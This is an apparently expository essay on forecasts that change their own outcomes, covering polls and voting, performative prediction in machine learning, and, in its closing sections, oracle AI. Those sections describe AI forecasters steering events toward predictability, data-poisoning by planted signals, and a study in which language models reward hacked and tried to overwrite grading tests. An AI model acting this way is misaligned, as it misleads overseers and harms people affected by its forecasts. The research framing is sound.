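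Totals can also hide reactions. If 3% of voters move to the leader and another 3% move away from him, the result is the same as if nobody had read the poll. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, therefore followed individual voters. A month before Poland's 2019 parliamentary election, they asked roughly 1,000 voters how they would vote, and afterwards they asked how they had voted. People who knew little about politics were more likely to switch to one of the two leading parties, and people who cared about fairness were more likely to switch to one of the three trailing ones. Simulated elections in the United States and the European Union confirmed both patterns.

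A pollster who forecasts only vote totals needs to know only the net reaction to the poll, so the task is easier when bandwagon and underdog effects cancel. But the net reaction differs between countries. Lammers and colleagues cite a study of Brazil's 2018 presidential election, in which technical faults made some people vote after the first results were out, that found a sizeable bandwagon effect and no underdog effect. They also cite a study of Indian states that banned the publication of polls at different times. Trailing parties there did better where voters could see polls, so a pollster who used the Brazilian figure in India would correct in the wrong direction.

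### Voting after the result is known

The best measurement of voters staying at home comes from a change in French law. Until 2005, all of France voted on Sundays, including the overseas territories. At 8 p.m. Paris time, television channels broadcast an estimate of the result that is typically within 0.3 points of each candidate's final share. French Polynesia had this estimate by 9 a.m. on its own voting day, and the territories off the American coast had it by 2 p.m. Since 2005, these western territories have voted on Saturday.

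Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, compared turnout in five western territories with turnout in the rest of France. The eastern territories vote before the mainland, so they never knew its result. Between the 2002 and 2007 presidential elections, turnout rose from 55% to 64% in the eastern territories and from 46% to 65% in the western ones. After statistical adjustments, the researchers estimate that knowing the result lowered turnout by about 11 points. Their other estimates ranged from 6 to 18 points.

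They also checked parliamentary elections, in which the mainland's votes do not decide who represents a territory, and found no significant change. This makes it less likely that people in the western territories had become keener on voting. However, Granzier-Nakajima, Pons and Tricaud (2021) point out in *The Large Effects of a Small Win* that all the western territories changed their voting day at once, so it is still hard to rule out another cause that affected them at the same time.

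The western voters knew who had won, but a poll published a week before an election leaves some doubt, so it should keep fewer people at home. The broadcast estimate changed what people did but stayed accurate, because the western territories have only about 1.5% of the French electorate, and in nearly every round their votes could not have changed the outcome.

Morton and colleagues also report a bandwagon effect, but their evidence for it is weaker. Before the reform, candidates with bigger leads on the mainland also had bigger leads in the western territories. After it, each extra point of lead on the mainland went with a lead about 4 points smaller in the west. The researchers infer that western voters used to follow the announced winner. But after the reform, western voters had not heard the mainland results when they voted, so the later pattern must reflect which candidates they preferred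 anyway. That pattern also rests on only four rounds of voting, in 2007 and 2012. Nicolas Sarkozy won the first election and François Hollande the second, and western voters may have preferred Hollande.

### First place by a few votes

Granzier-Nakajima and colleagues studied 22,557 French local and parliamentary races from 1958 to 2017 that went to a second round. The top two candidates always qualify for that round, others qualify if they pass a threshold, and any of them may withdraw. When two candidates are almost level in the first round, chance largely decides who finishes ahead. If the candidates who finish just ahead then do better a week later, the ranking itself is probably the cause.

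| Nearly tied in the first round | Stayed in for the second round | Won the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Second place | 94.1% | 45.8% |
| First place | 99.7% | 51.6% |
| Third place | 57.2% | 4.8% |
| Second place | 80.7% | 14.7% |
| Fourth place | 30.0% | 0.5% |
| Third place | 44.6% | 2.7% |

Much of the advantage of finishing first comes from candidates withdrawing, since allied parties often agree that whichever of their candidates finished behind will drop out. Tactical voting and these agreements matter most when a third candidate threatens the top two. In races where the third candidate also qualified and was within 2.5 percentage points of the second, finishing first raised the chance of winning by 15 points. Over all races with a third qualifier, the increase was about 5 points and could have been due to chance.

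Granzier-Nakajima and colleagues looked at races in which only two candidates qualified to isolate the bandwagon effect, since voters had no tactical reason to desert either candidate. Finishing first still raised the chance of winning by 5.9 points. They estimate that finishing first added 1.0 to 1.9 points to a candidate's vote share, and attribute this mainly to people who want to be on the winning side.

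Their own figures suggest that the effect on votes is smaller. Runners-up who stayed in averaged 50.0% of the second-round vote, so their opponents in these two-candidate races also averaged 50.0%. The extra share therefore seems to come from races in which the runner-up withdrew and the leader took every vote unopposed. When the two candidates came from different political camps, close runners-up did not withdraw, and the leaders finished only 0.2 points ahead on average, too little to distinguish from zero. The leaders won these races about 5 percentage points more often, but a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten.

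These results are also relevant to Scriven's objection that many voters might desert a candidate as soon as she was forecast to win. A narrow first place gives voters a similar signal, and it did not reduce French candidates' votes.

Evidence from close American races points in the same direction. *On Public Opinion Polls and Voter Turnout* examines elections for state governor from 1990 to 2005 and reports that the leader in the polls won by more than predicted only where the electorate was closely divided. Undecided voters already leaning towards the leader could produce the same pattern.

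### A 52% share and an 84% chance

Since 2008, American news organisations have increasingly published a candidate's chance of winning alongside or instead of her expected share of the vote. The two numbers can look very different. Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, gives the example of a candidate polling at 52% with a margin of error of 4 points. This implies an 84% chance of winning the popular vote, though newspapers used to call such a result a statistical tie.

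Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021), in *Projecting Confidence*, argue that such numbers keep people from voting. They start from a standard model in which a person votes if P × B + D is greater than C. P is the chance that her vote decides the election, B is what she gains if her candidate wins, D is the satisfaction of doing her duty, and C is the time and trouble of voting. A forecast that makes the result look certain lowers P.

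In their first experiment, with 4,151 Americans, people who saw a candidate's chance of winning were more certain of the result than people who saw the equivalent vote share. About one in ten confused the two, taking an 85% chance of winning for 85% of the vote. The experiment did not show an effect on whether people intended to vote, but 93% said they would, which left little room for one. Westwood and colleagues then had people play a game that simulated elections and made voting costly. Turnout fell as the published chance of winning moved away from 50%, while published vote shares had no detectable effect.

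Nate Silver, the best-known American election forecaster, replied that the experiment contradicted the argument because people who saw probabilities were underconfident. Gelman could not find evidence for this in the paper. He also compared the paper with experiments by Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen, who disputed its conclusion about turnout. In one experiment, people who saw Hillary Clinton's chance of winning in 2016 guessed that she would get 60.5% of the vote, when the forecast was 52.6%. So both teams found that probabilities make a lead look too large. Urminsky and Shen also asked people whether they intended to vote and found no significant difference in the pooled answers of 854 people, but a sample that small could miss an effect large enough to decide a close election. Gelman concluded that he did not know.

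Westwood and colleagues also used surveys from American elections between 1952 and 2016. People who expected one candidate to win "by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote than people who expected a close race. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for past voting, party and the actual margin, but the two groups may differ in other ways.

Forecasts can also move betting odds. On the night of the 2018 elections to the House of Representatives, Silver's website FiveThirtyEight misread partial counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning. Westwood and colleagues note that the odds of a Republican win on the betting market PredictIt then rose above 50%, and that interest rates on American government bonds jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Betting odds may therefore not give traders an independent check on a forecast. The episode lasted part of one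 evening and involved traders, so it is not evidence that betting odds change votes.

### How large a correction

The survey figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote in a two-party election if nobody published a forecast, and that publishing her lead convinces 30% of her supporters that she will win easily, about the share of Democrats who expected a comfortable win for Clinton in 2016. If those supporters are 2.5% less likely to vote, she loses 0.75% of her votes. Her share falls from 52% to about 51.8%, assuming the other candidate's supporters all still vote.

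The forecast that comes true is therefore 51.8%. The reaction is about a tenth of a point for each published point of lead, compared with half a point in the imaginary underdog election. It shrinks further if some of her opponents also think the race is over. With Gelman's margin of error, the correction lowers her chance of winning from 84% to 82%.

No poll is accurate enough for this to matter much. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points from sampling alone, and Westwood and colleagues cite research showing that the true error of polls is often about twice the published one. In their account, forecasters combine many polls and try to allow for errors that the polls share, but there is no step for the effect of publication. A reader of Gelman's post argued that there should be one, because forecasters are responsible for the impact of their forecasts. For a two-party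 contest, leaving it out is reasonable.

It is less reasonable for a forecast of turnout. A pollster who privately expected 65% of French Polynesians to vote would have had to publish about 54% if voters there were going to hear the mainland's result first.

Races with several similar candidates are harder still. According to a reply in *About those claims that the election forecasts hurt the Democrats in November* (2021), polls can affect American primaries in many ways, because voters are choosing within one party and can't go by party labels. Suppose candidates A and B appeal to the same 60% of voters, who split evenly between them, and C has the other 40%. Half the supporters of whichever of A and B is behind in the published poll will switch to the other. A poll showing 45% for A and 15% for B would then come true, and so would one with those two figures swapped. As with the bank run,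 either forecast would fulfill itself, but here the choice of forecast would decide whether A or B is elected.

### Bans on late polls

Many countries restrict the publication of polls before voting ends. Morton and colleagues cite a 2003 survey of 66 countries, in which 59 allowed exit polls (polls of people who have just voted) but 41 of those prohibited publishing the results until voting had ended. Germany can fine those who publish early up to €50,000. In 1977, France banned opinion polls for the week before each round of voting, and in 2002 it shortened the ban to the day before the vote and the day itself. The United States has no such law, but Gill (2020) reports in *Voters Often Opt for Candidate They Expect to Win* that some news organisations have agreed to hold back results from the East until voting ends on the West Coast.

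The French turnout figures support bans on exit polls more strongly than bans on earlier polls, whose measured effects are smaller. A ban also takes away information that people could use. Tactical voters, for example, need to know who can win. In *Asymmetric Information and the Electoral Momentum of Public Opinion Polls*, Cukierman (1986) showed that following the leader can also be sensible for voters who know little about the candidates. In his model, some voters know how able each candidate is and their answers affect the polls, so other voters can treat a high poll rating as evidence of ability.

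These voters can still be misled, because a candidate may also rise in the polls when public opinion moves towards his position. Suppose opinion shifts to the right and the right-wing candidate climbs from 50% to 55%. The less informed half of the electorate takes part of the rise as a sign of ability, and one in twenty of them switches to him. He gets 57.5%, although he is no more able than before. Without the poll, however, those voters would have missed any real difference in ability.

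Bans are also difficult to enforce. In 2009, exit polls from German regional elections leaked on Twitter before voting ended. Belgian and Swiss newspapers, which French law does not cover, have published early estimates of French results, and in 2007 several of their websites crashed because so many French readers tried to read the estimates. Moving the western territories' vote to Saturday avoids this problem there, because no mainland results exist yet to leak. In two-round elections, no ban can keep voters from knowing how others voted in the first round, because the official results are published a week before the second.

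## From 2020: Models whose predictions change their data

Publishing a poll usually shifts a two-party election by less than the poll's error. Predictions about individuals can have larger effects, because somebody often acts on them. If a bank predicts that an applicant may not repay a loan, it charges her a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give this example in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the study of the problem in machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about.

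A machine-learning model is a formula that turns facts about a person into a prediction. Training sets the formula's adjustable numbers, its parameters, to the values with the lowest loss, which is the average penalty for errors on past data. The standard theory assumes that the data stay the same whichever model a company uses. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues replaced this assumption with a distribution map, which gives the data that would result from using each model. It resembles the reaction function of 1954, but it covers changes in the facts the model relies on as well as in the outcome.

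### A bank with two groups of applicants

The paper illustrates the idea with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to loans. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have weak credit records and half have strong ones. If the bank predicted the same risk for everyone, 70% of the weak group and 30% of the strong group would default. The bank's model has one parameter, a spread. It predicts 50% plus the spread for the weak group and 50% minus the spread for the strong group. Because the predictions affect interest rates, each point of spread raises the weak group's default rate by a quarter of a point and lowers the strong group's by the same amount.

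The bank first trains on data from before it had a model, so it chooses a spread of 20 points and predicts 70% and 30%. Once it acts on these predictions, the default rates become 75% and 25%. It retrains, chooses a spread of 25 points, and the rates change again. The predictions come true at a spread of 26.7 points, the solution of s = 20 + s/4.

| Spread | Predicted default rates | Actual default rates | Average squared error |
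|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 70% and 30% | 75% and 25% | 0.190 |
| 26.7 points | 76.7% and 23.3% | 76.7% and 23.3% | 0.179 |
| 40 points | 90% and 10% | 80% and 20% | 0.170 |

The 26.7-point model is performatively stable, meaning that it is the best model for the data it brings about. The 40-point model is performatively optimal, meaning that it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it brings about. Its predictions are off by 10 points, but it makes the weak group more likely to default and the strong group less likely, so the outcomes in both groups become easier to predict.

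Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of lowering the loss learning and steering. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means changing the data to make them easier to fit. A bank that uses the stable model and tests the 40-point model on its current data finds that the 40-point model has an average error of 0.197, compared with 0.179 for the stable model, so it keeps the stable one. It can discover the 40-point model's advantage only by using it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

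The 40-point model is optimal only in that it has the lowest prediction error. Weak applicants default more often under it than under either of the others. The bank's loan officers may stop trusting a model that predicts a 90% default rate when 80% default. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites a related warning by Cowgill and Stevenson that building social preferences into predictions can backfire, because the officials who make the final decisions may not share those preferences and may ignore the predictions.

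### When retraining settles

Companies commonly respond to changing data by retraining their models. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues treat repeated retraining as a search for a stable model, and they prove that it succeeds if people's reactions are weak enough. Their condition uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the parameters move by one unit. (The distance between two sets of data is the least average distance by which someone would have to move the points of one to turn it into the other.)
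- The strong convexity, γ, is a minimum for how sharply the loss curve bends. Its slope rises by at least γ for each unit by which the parameter increases.
- The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope changes when a data point moves by one unit.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if ε is less than γ/β. The proof compares two models whose parameters are a distance d apart.

1. The data that they bring about differ by at most εd.
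2. The loss curves for the two sets of data therefore differ in slope by at most βεd at any point.
3. At the lowest point of the first curve, its slope is zero, so the second curve's slope there is at most βεd. Since that slope changes by at least γ per unit, the second curve's lowest point is at most βεd/γ away.

Retraining moves each of the two models to the lowest point of its own curve, so the distance between them is now at most εβ/γ times what it was. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. A stable model does not move when the bank retrains it, so every other model approaches it with repeated retraining. There cannot be a second stable model, because retraining would have to shrink the distance between the two without moving either.

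For a forecast of a single number with a squared penalty, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1, the same limit as for farmers who expect last year's price. Suppose a navigation service predicts the delay on a main road, and retrains by using the last observed delay as its next prediction. In one city, the delay in minutes is 30 minus half the prediction. In another, where drivers react more strongly, the delay is 44 minus 1.2 times the prediction. A prediction of 20 minutes would come true in both cities.

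| Round | Prediction where ε is 0.5 | Prediction where ε is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 21.3 | 27.2 |
| 3 | 19.4 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 20.3 | 30.4 |
| 5 | 19.8 | 7.6 |

The error halves each round in the first city. In the second, it grows by a fifth each round, and the predictions swing more widely until they alternate between 0 and 44 minutes forever.

Partial corrections help, as in Palacio-Vera's crowd of hermits. The prediction in the second city would settle quickly if the service moved it only halfway to the latest delay. Partial corrections don't help when reactions are strong and self-fulfilling.

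Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their assumptions does not hold. In one of their examples, which behaves like the contrarian driver, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

Retraining can also succeed when the condition does not hold. The researchers simulated a lender that predicts defaults from ten facts about each of 18,357 people in a public credit dataset. Applicants could alter three of these facts, such as how many credit lines they had open, to look safer. The lender's model settled within a few rounds when applicants altered their data a little, but not when they altered it a lot. A version that adjusted the model in small steps also settled in the milder cases, although none of the cases met the condition under which the researchers had proved that it would settle. The simulated applicants followed a formula, so the simulation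 tests the method but does not show how real borrowers react.

### Is the reaction that smooth?

The 2020 theory does not explain why people react as they do. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the theory assumes small changes in the model have small effects on the data, whereas other researchers derive people's reactions from their aims. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that assuming every applicant knows the model exactly and games it perfectly leads to unrealistic jumps in the reactions. If some applicants do not react at all while the others game the model perfectly, a stable model may not exist.

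The theory also assumes that reusing a model always leads to the same data, which is not true of a traffic service that has lost its drivers' trust. Góis and colleagues extended the theory in 2024 to allow for lost trust.

Smooth reactions are also unlikely where officials use a cut-off. School counsellors, for example, often give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed level, so a tiny change in the prediction can decide whether a student gets help. Perdomo writes that nearly all earlier proofs that a method reaches a stable model required some form of continuity. He mentions one exception, a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues on competition between mortgage lenders.

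### Perdomo's return to the 1954 question

The 1954 proofs gave no method for finding a correct public forecast. Perdomo's 2025 paper gives one that works even if a small change in the forecast can abruptly change how people react. The forecaster must pass a chosen set of tests. Each test gives every case a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on facts about the person and on the forecast, and the forecaster passes if the weighted errors average nearly zero. A test that weights everyone equally checks only the overall average, as in 1954, while one that gives smokers a weight of 1 and everyone else 0 checks the forecasts for smokers.

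In the version that Perdomo works out in detail, a clinic that forecasts heart disease would proceed as follows.

1. When a patient arrives, the clinic's program calculates a score for each forecast that it could make. The score is the sum of all past errors (the outcome minus the forecast), with each error weighted by how similar that case is to the new patient and the forecast under consideration. Two cases count as similar if the tests give them similar weights.
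2. If the score for a forecast of 100% is zero or more, the program forecasts 100%. Otherwise, if the score for 0% is zero or less, it forecasts 0%. In all other cases, it finds a forecast with a score of zero by repeatedly halving the range.
3. The clinic records the outcome and uses it in the scores for later patients.
4. After n patients, the clinic stops learning and keeps all n forecasting rules that it used along the way. For each later patient, it draws one of them at random and gives that rule's forecast.

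The first three steps are a form of defensive forecasting. A score of zero means that the new error, whichever way it goes, does not reinforce the past ones. With k tests, the sum of the squares of their accumulated errors therefore rises by at most k with each patient. After n patients, no test's accumulated error exceeds √(kn), or an average of √(k/n) per patient.

The fourth step turns this record into a predictor for new patients. With k tests and n patients, its average error on every test is at most √(k/n) + 4√((ln k + ln(1/δ))/n), with probability 1 − δ. The second term allows for an unrepresentative sample. With 20 tests and 95% confidence, the limit is 14 percentage points after 10,000 patients, 4.5 points after 100,000 and 1.4 points after a million.

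These averages are over all patients, so errors within a small group can be larger. If a fifth of the patients smoke, the forecasts for smokers can be off by 7 points on average and still meet a limit of 1.4 points on the test for smokers.

The result also requires that the outcome lie within a fixed range and that the forecast change only the outcome. The theorem covers a patient who gives up smoking after hearing the forecast, but not applicants who open or close credit lines to influence a bank's model. Each person's outcome must depend only on their own facts and forecast, which excludes drivers whose delays depend on the forecasts that other drivers receive. The tests in the worked cases must change without jumps as the forecast changes, though people's reactions may jump. This allows the program to mix two nearly equal forecasts when people react differently to each.

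If the outcome is yes or no and the tests include the right comparisons, a forecaster who passes them is also performatively stable, meaning that no rival model in the comparison would have a noticeably lower squared error on the data the forecasts bring about. Unlike the 2020 theorem, this result holds when schools use a cut-off.

### A forecaster who is right and no use

Perdomo also shows that passing the tests can have little value. In his example, everyone gets the same kind of forecast of a yes-or-no outcome. The actual chance of a yes is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if it is above 50%.

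No single forecast matches the probability it produces, but a forecaster can announce 50% half of the time and 50.1% the other half. The event then happens 51% of the time after the first forecast and 49.1% after the second. Both the forecasts and the outcomes average 50.05%. Tests that vary continuously with the forecast give nearly the same result for 50% and 50.1%, so the forecaster passes them all. The average squared error is about 0.25, the same as from always forecasting 50%, which explains none of the variation in outcomes.

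A forecaster who always announces 0% would be wrong by one point, because the event would happen 1% of the time. But the average squared error would be only 0.01, as it would be for always announcing 100%. A test that jumped at 50% would not favour the better forecaster, since it would show the same one-point error in the first forecaster's record. Neither forecaster learns anything that distinguishes one person from another, and always announcing 0% or 100% works better only because it steers nearly everyone to the same outcome.

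Correct forecasts and low prediction error are therefore insufficient goals for someone whose forecasts affect the outcome. If the event is a heart attack, forecasts of 0% and 100% can be equally accurate, but nearly everyone has a heart attack after the second forecast and almost no one does after the first. Perdomo notes that a penalty can instead be designed to reward the outcome people want. His example is extreme, since few reactions follow the forecast so closely, but it is impossible to tell from a forecaster's record alone whether a better outcome was possible.

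### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

A school mainly wants to know whether students do better with a warning system than without it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) objects that the 2020 theory leaves out the case where nobody uses a model, so it cannot define the effect of introducing one.

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran such a system, the Dropout Early Warning System, from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 facts about each student in grades 6 to 9, and *Identifying At-Risk K-12 Students in Multimodal Online Environments* (2020) reports that it made predictions for over 225,000 students. According to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), each school received a list twice a year with each name marked green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red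 for high.

The state wanted these predictions to be self-defeating. If a school helps a student because of a red label and she graduates, the warning has worked even though the prediction looks wrong. If the warnings turn out to be accurate, it could be because nobody acted on them.

A researcher therefore has to separate the effect of the label from the risk that led to it. One approach is to predict graduation from both the facts about each student and the prediction the school saw. This works better when the school sees a few categories instead of a continuous score, because students with almost the same risk may then get different labels. A difference in their graduation rates would suggest that the label had an effect.

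In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues evaluated the state's dropout prediction system with nearly ten years of data and found that it ranked students accurately by their risk of dropping out. It may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but they could not rule out that it had no effect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that the state gave schools no instructions for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did. A weak effect could therefore mean that schools ignored the warnings or that their help did not work.

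Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also question whether schools need a prediction for each student. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that in highly segregated Wisconsin, data about whole schools or districts predict dropout just as reliably. The state could then direct money to the schools with the highest risk. The researchers argue that this would hold even if the individual predictions were highly accurate and schools had effective ways to help. Their reasoning depends on high inequality between schools, so it may not apply where students at risk are spread evenly across schools.

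### How far a search engine can steer

How strongly people react also depends on who makes the prediction. Morgenstern noted in 1928 that a monopoly forecast has more influence than one of several competing forecasts. In 2022, Hardt and colleagues turned this observation into a measure called performative power, the largest average change in people's data or behaviour that a firm could cause by altering its algorithm. A firm with no performative power can learn to predict people's behaviour but can't change it. In a simple model, a monopoly has the most power, and two firms offering perfect substitutes have none because users can switch freely between them.

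Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this power for online search in *An engine not a camera*. Their browser extension rearranged search results at random, as an update to the search engine's algorithm might, and they analysed tens of thousands of clicks. Consistently moving the top result down could cut its traffic by as much as 66%. People who install such an extension may not be typical users, but because the rearrangement was random, the difference in clicks came from position rather than page quality.

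A thought experiment from the same study shows how this figure could matter in a competition case such as the European Commission's against Google over its placing of its own shopping service above rivals. Suppose 80% of a rival's visitors from search engines come through Google, and the rival is among the top two results for 70% of those visits. If the effect on those visits is 80% of the 66% measured in the experiment, Google can influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the rival's search traffic, though the first three factors are assumptions.

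### Users who steer the model

Users can also influence predictions by changing the data from which a platform learns. In a 2023 model by Hardt and colleagues, a group of users agree to add an unusual signal to their data, such as a hidden watermark in their videos, and to pair it with the label they want the platform to predict, so that the platform learns to connect the two. If the group makes up a share α of the users, and a share ξ of the other users' data already carries the signal, the platform predicts the label for at least a fraction 1 − ξ(1 − α)/α of the cases with the signal.

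If the signal appears in 0.1% of other users' data, a group of 1% of users succeeds at least 90% of the time, and a group of 0.2% at least half the time. The theorem assumes that the platform learns the best possible predictor from its data and does not look for planted signals. The group's gain depends on the platform's power over outcomes. If the label decides which videos the platform promotes, and promotion adds $100 to a video's revenue, a success rate of 90% is worth $90 per video. If promotion has no effect on revenue, the group gains nothing from changing the prediction.

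## To 2026: AI systems as forecasters and as the subject of forecasts

Writers on AI safety use the term "oracle AI" for a system that makes forecasts and answers questions but does not act on its own. Since at least 2012, some have proposed such systems as a safer design than AI that pursues goals in the world. But people act on what a trusted oracle tells them, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy can increase its reward by influencing events as well as by learning about them.

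### The easiest forecast to get right

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that an oracle with this reward may make self-fulfilling forecasts. It adds that pushing the world towards predictability can be very dangerous even if the forecasts never come exactly true.

An example in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows how this could happen. A newspaper's AI system announces a chance p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers consider this figure when deciding whether to withdraw their money. The actual chance of a run is then p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), so a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would match the actual chance. The table gives the average squared error of six possible forecasts.

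| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance of a run | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same error, although the first probably leaves the bank safe and the second probably ruins it. Announcing that a run is certain gives the lowest error. That forecast is 5.4 points too high, but it makes the outcome more predictable than any accurate forecast does. Under the logarithmic penalty that developers use to train language models, the best forecast is about 97%, which leads to a run 94% of the time.

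This calculation does not require the system to want a run. If readers reacted in exactly the opposite way, the system would do best by announcing that the bank was certainly safe.

The problem arises only if the score depends on events that happen after people read the forecast. A system that learns from past events, or from forecasts that nobody reads until the event is over, gets no reward for steering. The system also has to discover which forecasts steer well. *Predicting perverse donors* discusses whether a system that only makes predictions could bring about extreme outcomes that people would never have thought of. That depends on whether the system can search widely enough to find predictions of such outcomes, and on how strongly those predictions confirm themselves compared with ordinary ones, which the post describes as very hard to tell.

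### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a design that removes the reward for steering. Their "counterfactual oracle" could work as follows.

1. The oracle writes down its forecast.
2. A random draw decides whether anyone will read it. On one day in 100, say, a machine erases the forecast unread.
3. On those days, the developers compare the erased forecast with what happened and give the oracle a score. On all other days, people read the forecast and the oracle gets no score.

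The oracle can earn a good score only on days when its forecast has no effect, so its best answer is always a private prediction, meaning what would happen if nobody read the forecast. In the bridge example, it would publicly forecast that 70% of drivers will take the bridge, and only 55% would take it. The design therefore can't be relied on for public forecasts that come true. It would suit an official who wants to know what will happen if she does nothing, and who can keep the answer to herself.

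The design also has practical drawbacks. With one erasure in 100, a daily forecaster gets a score fewer than four times a year. If two newspapers each have such an oracle but draw separately, the first newspaper's forecast still influences readers on the day the second's is erased. Each oracle then learns to predict a world that the other is influencing, and together they may drift into the forecasts that the design was meant to prevent. To avoid this, all the oracles would have to share one random draw.

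Removing the reward may not be enough for a very capable system. Suppose it has learned that a certain forecasting system is usually right, without recognising that system as itself. It might then work out what that system would say and repeat it, which could again produce a forecast that comes true only because it was made.

### Changing the score

Another approach is to let people read the forecasts but reward the forecaster differently. A scoring rule is "proper" if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the probability she believes. The squared and logarithmic penalties are proper, but only if the forecast does not affect the event. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper rule, there is a reaction function with only one self-consistent forecast under which some other forecast scores better.

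Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studied two ways an event might respond to a forecast. In the "drift" model, the chance of the event moves part of the way towards the forecast, as when a forecast of inflation makes people buy early and so raises prices. In the "reversion" model, a forecast close to 0 or 100% pushes the chance back towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory seems certain. The table shows what each model implies under the squared penalty for an event that would have a 70% chance without a published forecast.

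| Reaction | Forecast that comes true | Forecast with the best average score | Chance of the event after that forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, a fifth of the way | 70% | 76.7% | 71.3% |
| Drift, two-fifths of the way | 70% | 100% | 82% |
| Reversion | 67.5% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

The forecaster exaggerates if the event drifts and understates if it reverts, so correcting the published figure requires knowing which model applies. For financial markets, the direction is still an open question. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) aims to evaluate how likely a very influential market oracle's predictions are to negate themselves rather than fulfill themselves.

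Chan proposes auditing the forecaster. Suppose an auditor catches a false report with a probability equal to the square of the report's distance from 70%, and the fine equals the largest possible penalty for a wrong forecast. In the first row of the table, the exaggeration then falls from 6.7 points to 2.5. A fine ten times as large reduces it to 0.4 points. To remove the exaggeration entirely, Chan would pay the forecaster a fixed amount whatever happens, so that its only incentive is to avoid the fine.

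Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm, and that the auditor would need some knowledge of the true probability. Another problem is that he treats only the original 70% as honest. In the reversion model, publishing 70% lowers the chance to 66.8%. His audit would therefore punish a forecast of 67.5%, the only one that stays accurate once published.

Oesterheld and colleagues aim for self-consistent forecasts instead. For events with two possible outcomes, they designed scoring rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired, if the strength of the reaction has a known limit. They also proved that every rule with such a guarantee has to reward accuracy unequally, and that the rewards become more unequal as the guarantee gets tighter. The rule might have to pay a human expert millions of dollars for accurate forecasts near 67% and a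 few cents for accurate forecasts near 50%. An AI system trained with such a rule might become much worse at forecasts near 50%.

With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can give the guarantee, and the unavoidable error grows with the strength of the reaction. A simulation estimated the size of the error under the ordinary squared penalty, using 1,000 random reaction functions for events with five outcomes. In the 948 cases where the calculation finished in time, the best-scoring forecasts were off by 0.10 on average, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. A forecast that is 7 points too high for one outcome and 7 points too low for another is off by about this much. The reactions were all randomly drawn straight-line functions, so the figure is weak evidence about real events.

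When several forecasts would each come true if published, even a rule that guarantees near-accuracy rewards the forecaster most for choosing the highest or the lowest, depending on the rule. For the newspaper's bank, that means 90% or 10%. A designer who knows that a run is bad can pick a rule that favours the lower figure, but for many questions nobody knows in advance which outcome is better.

The last option is to stop rewarding the forecaster for the combined effect of the forecast and the reaction. Retraining the system on the latest outcomes does this, and if the forecasts settle, they are accurate. In the bank example, a system that starts at 50% moves gradually down to 10%, while one that starts at 70% moves up to 90%. The system has no incentive to prefer either result, but what happens to the bank depends on where the developers happened to start. Oesterheld and colleagues see an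 advantage in this because nothing is optimising the choice between the two results, though depositors would be worse off in the second case.

### Forecasts in the training text

Language models can also be the subject of forecasts. They learn from large amounts of internet text, some of which discusses how AI systems behave or will behave, including science fiction about machines that turn on people. In his March 2025 essay *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, Alex Turner argued that such text could help produce the behaviour it describes, and he called for experiments. Researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

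*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports an early experiment on a milder fault, reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers had a model write two sets of documents that discussed reward hacking without showing examples of it. Documents in the first set took place in an imaginary world where Anthropic's model Claude often reward hacks, and those in the second in a world where it never does. In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after training on the second. Two smaller models did not follow this pattern. The kind of further training that developers give models before release removed most of the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the tests that grade a program.

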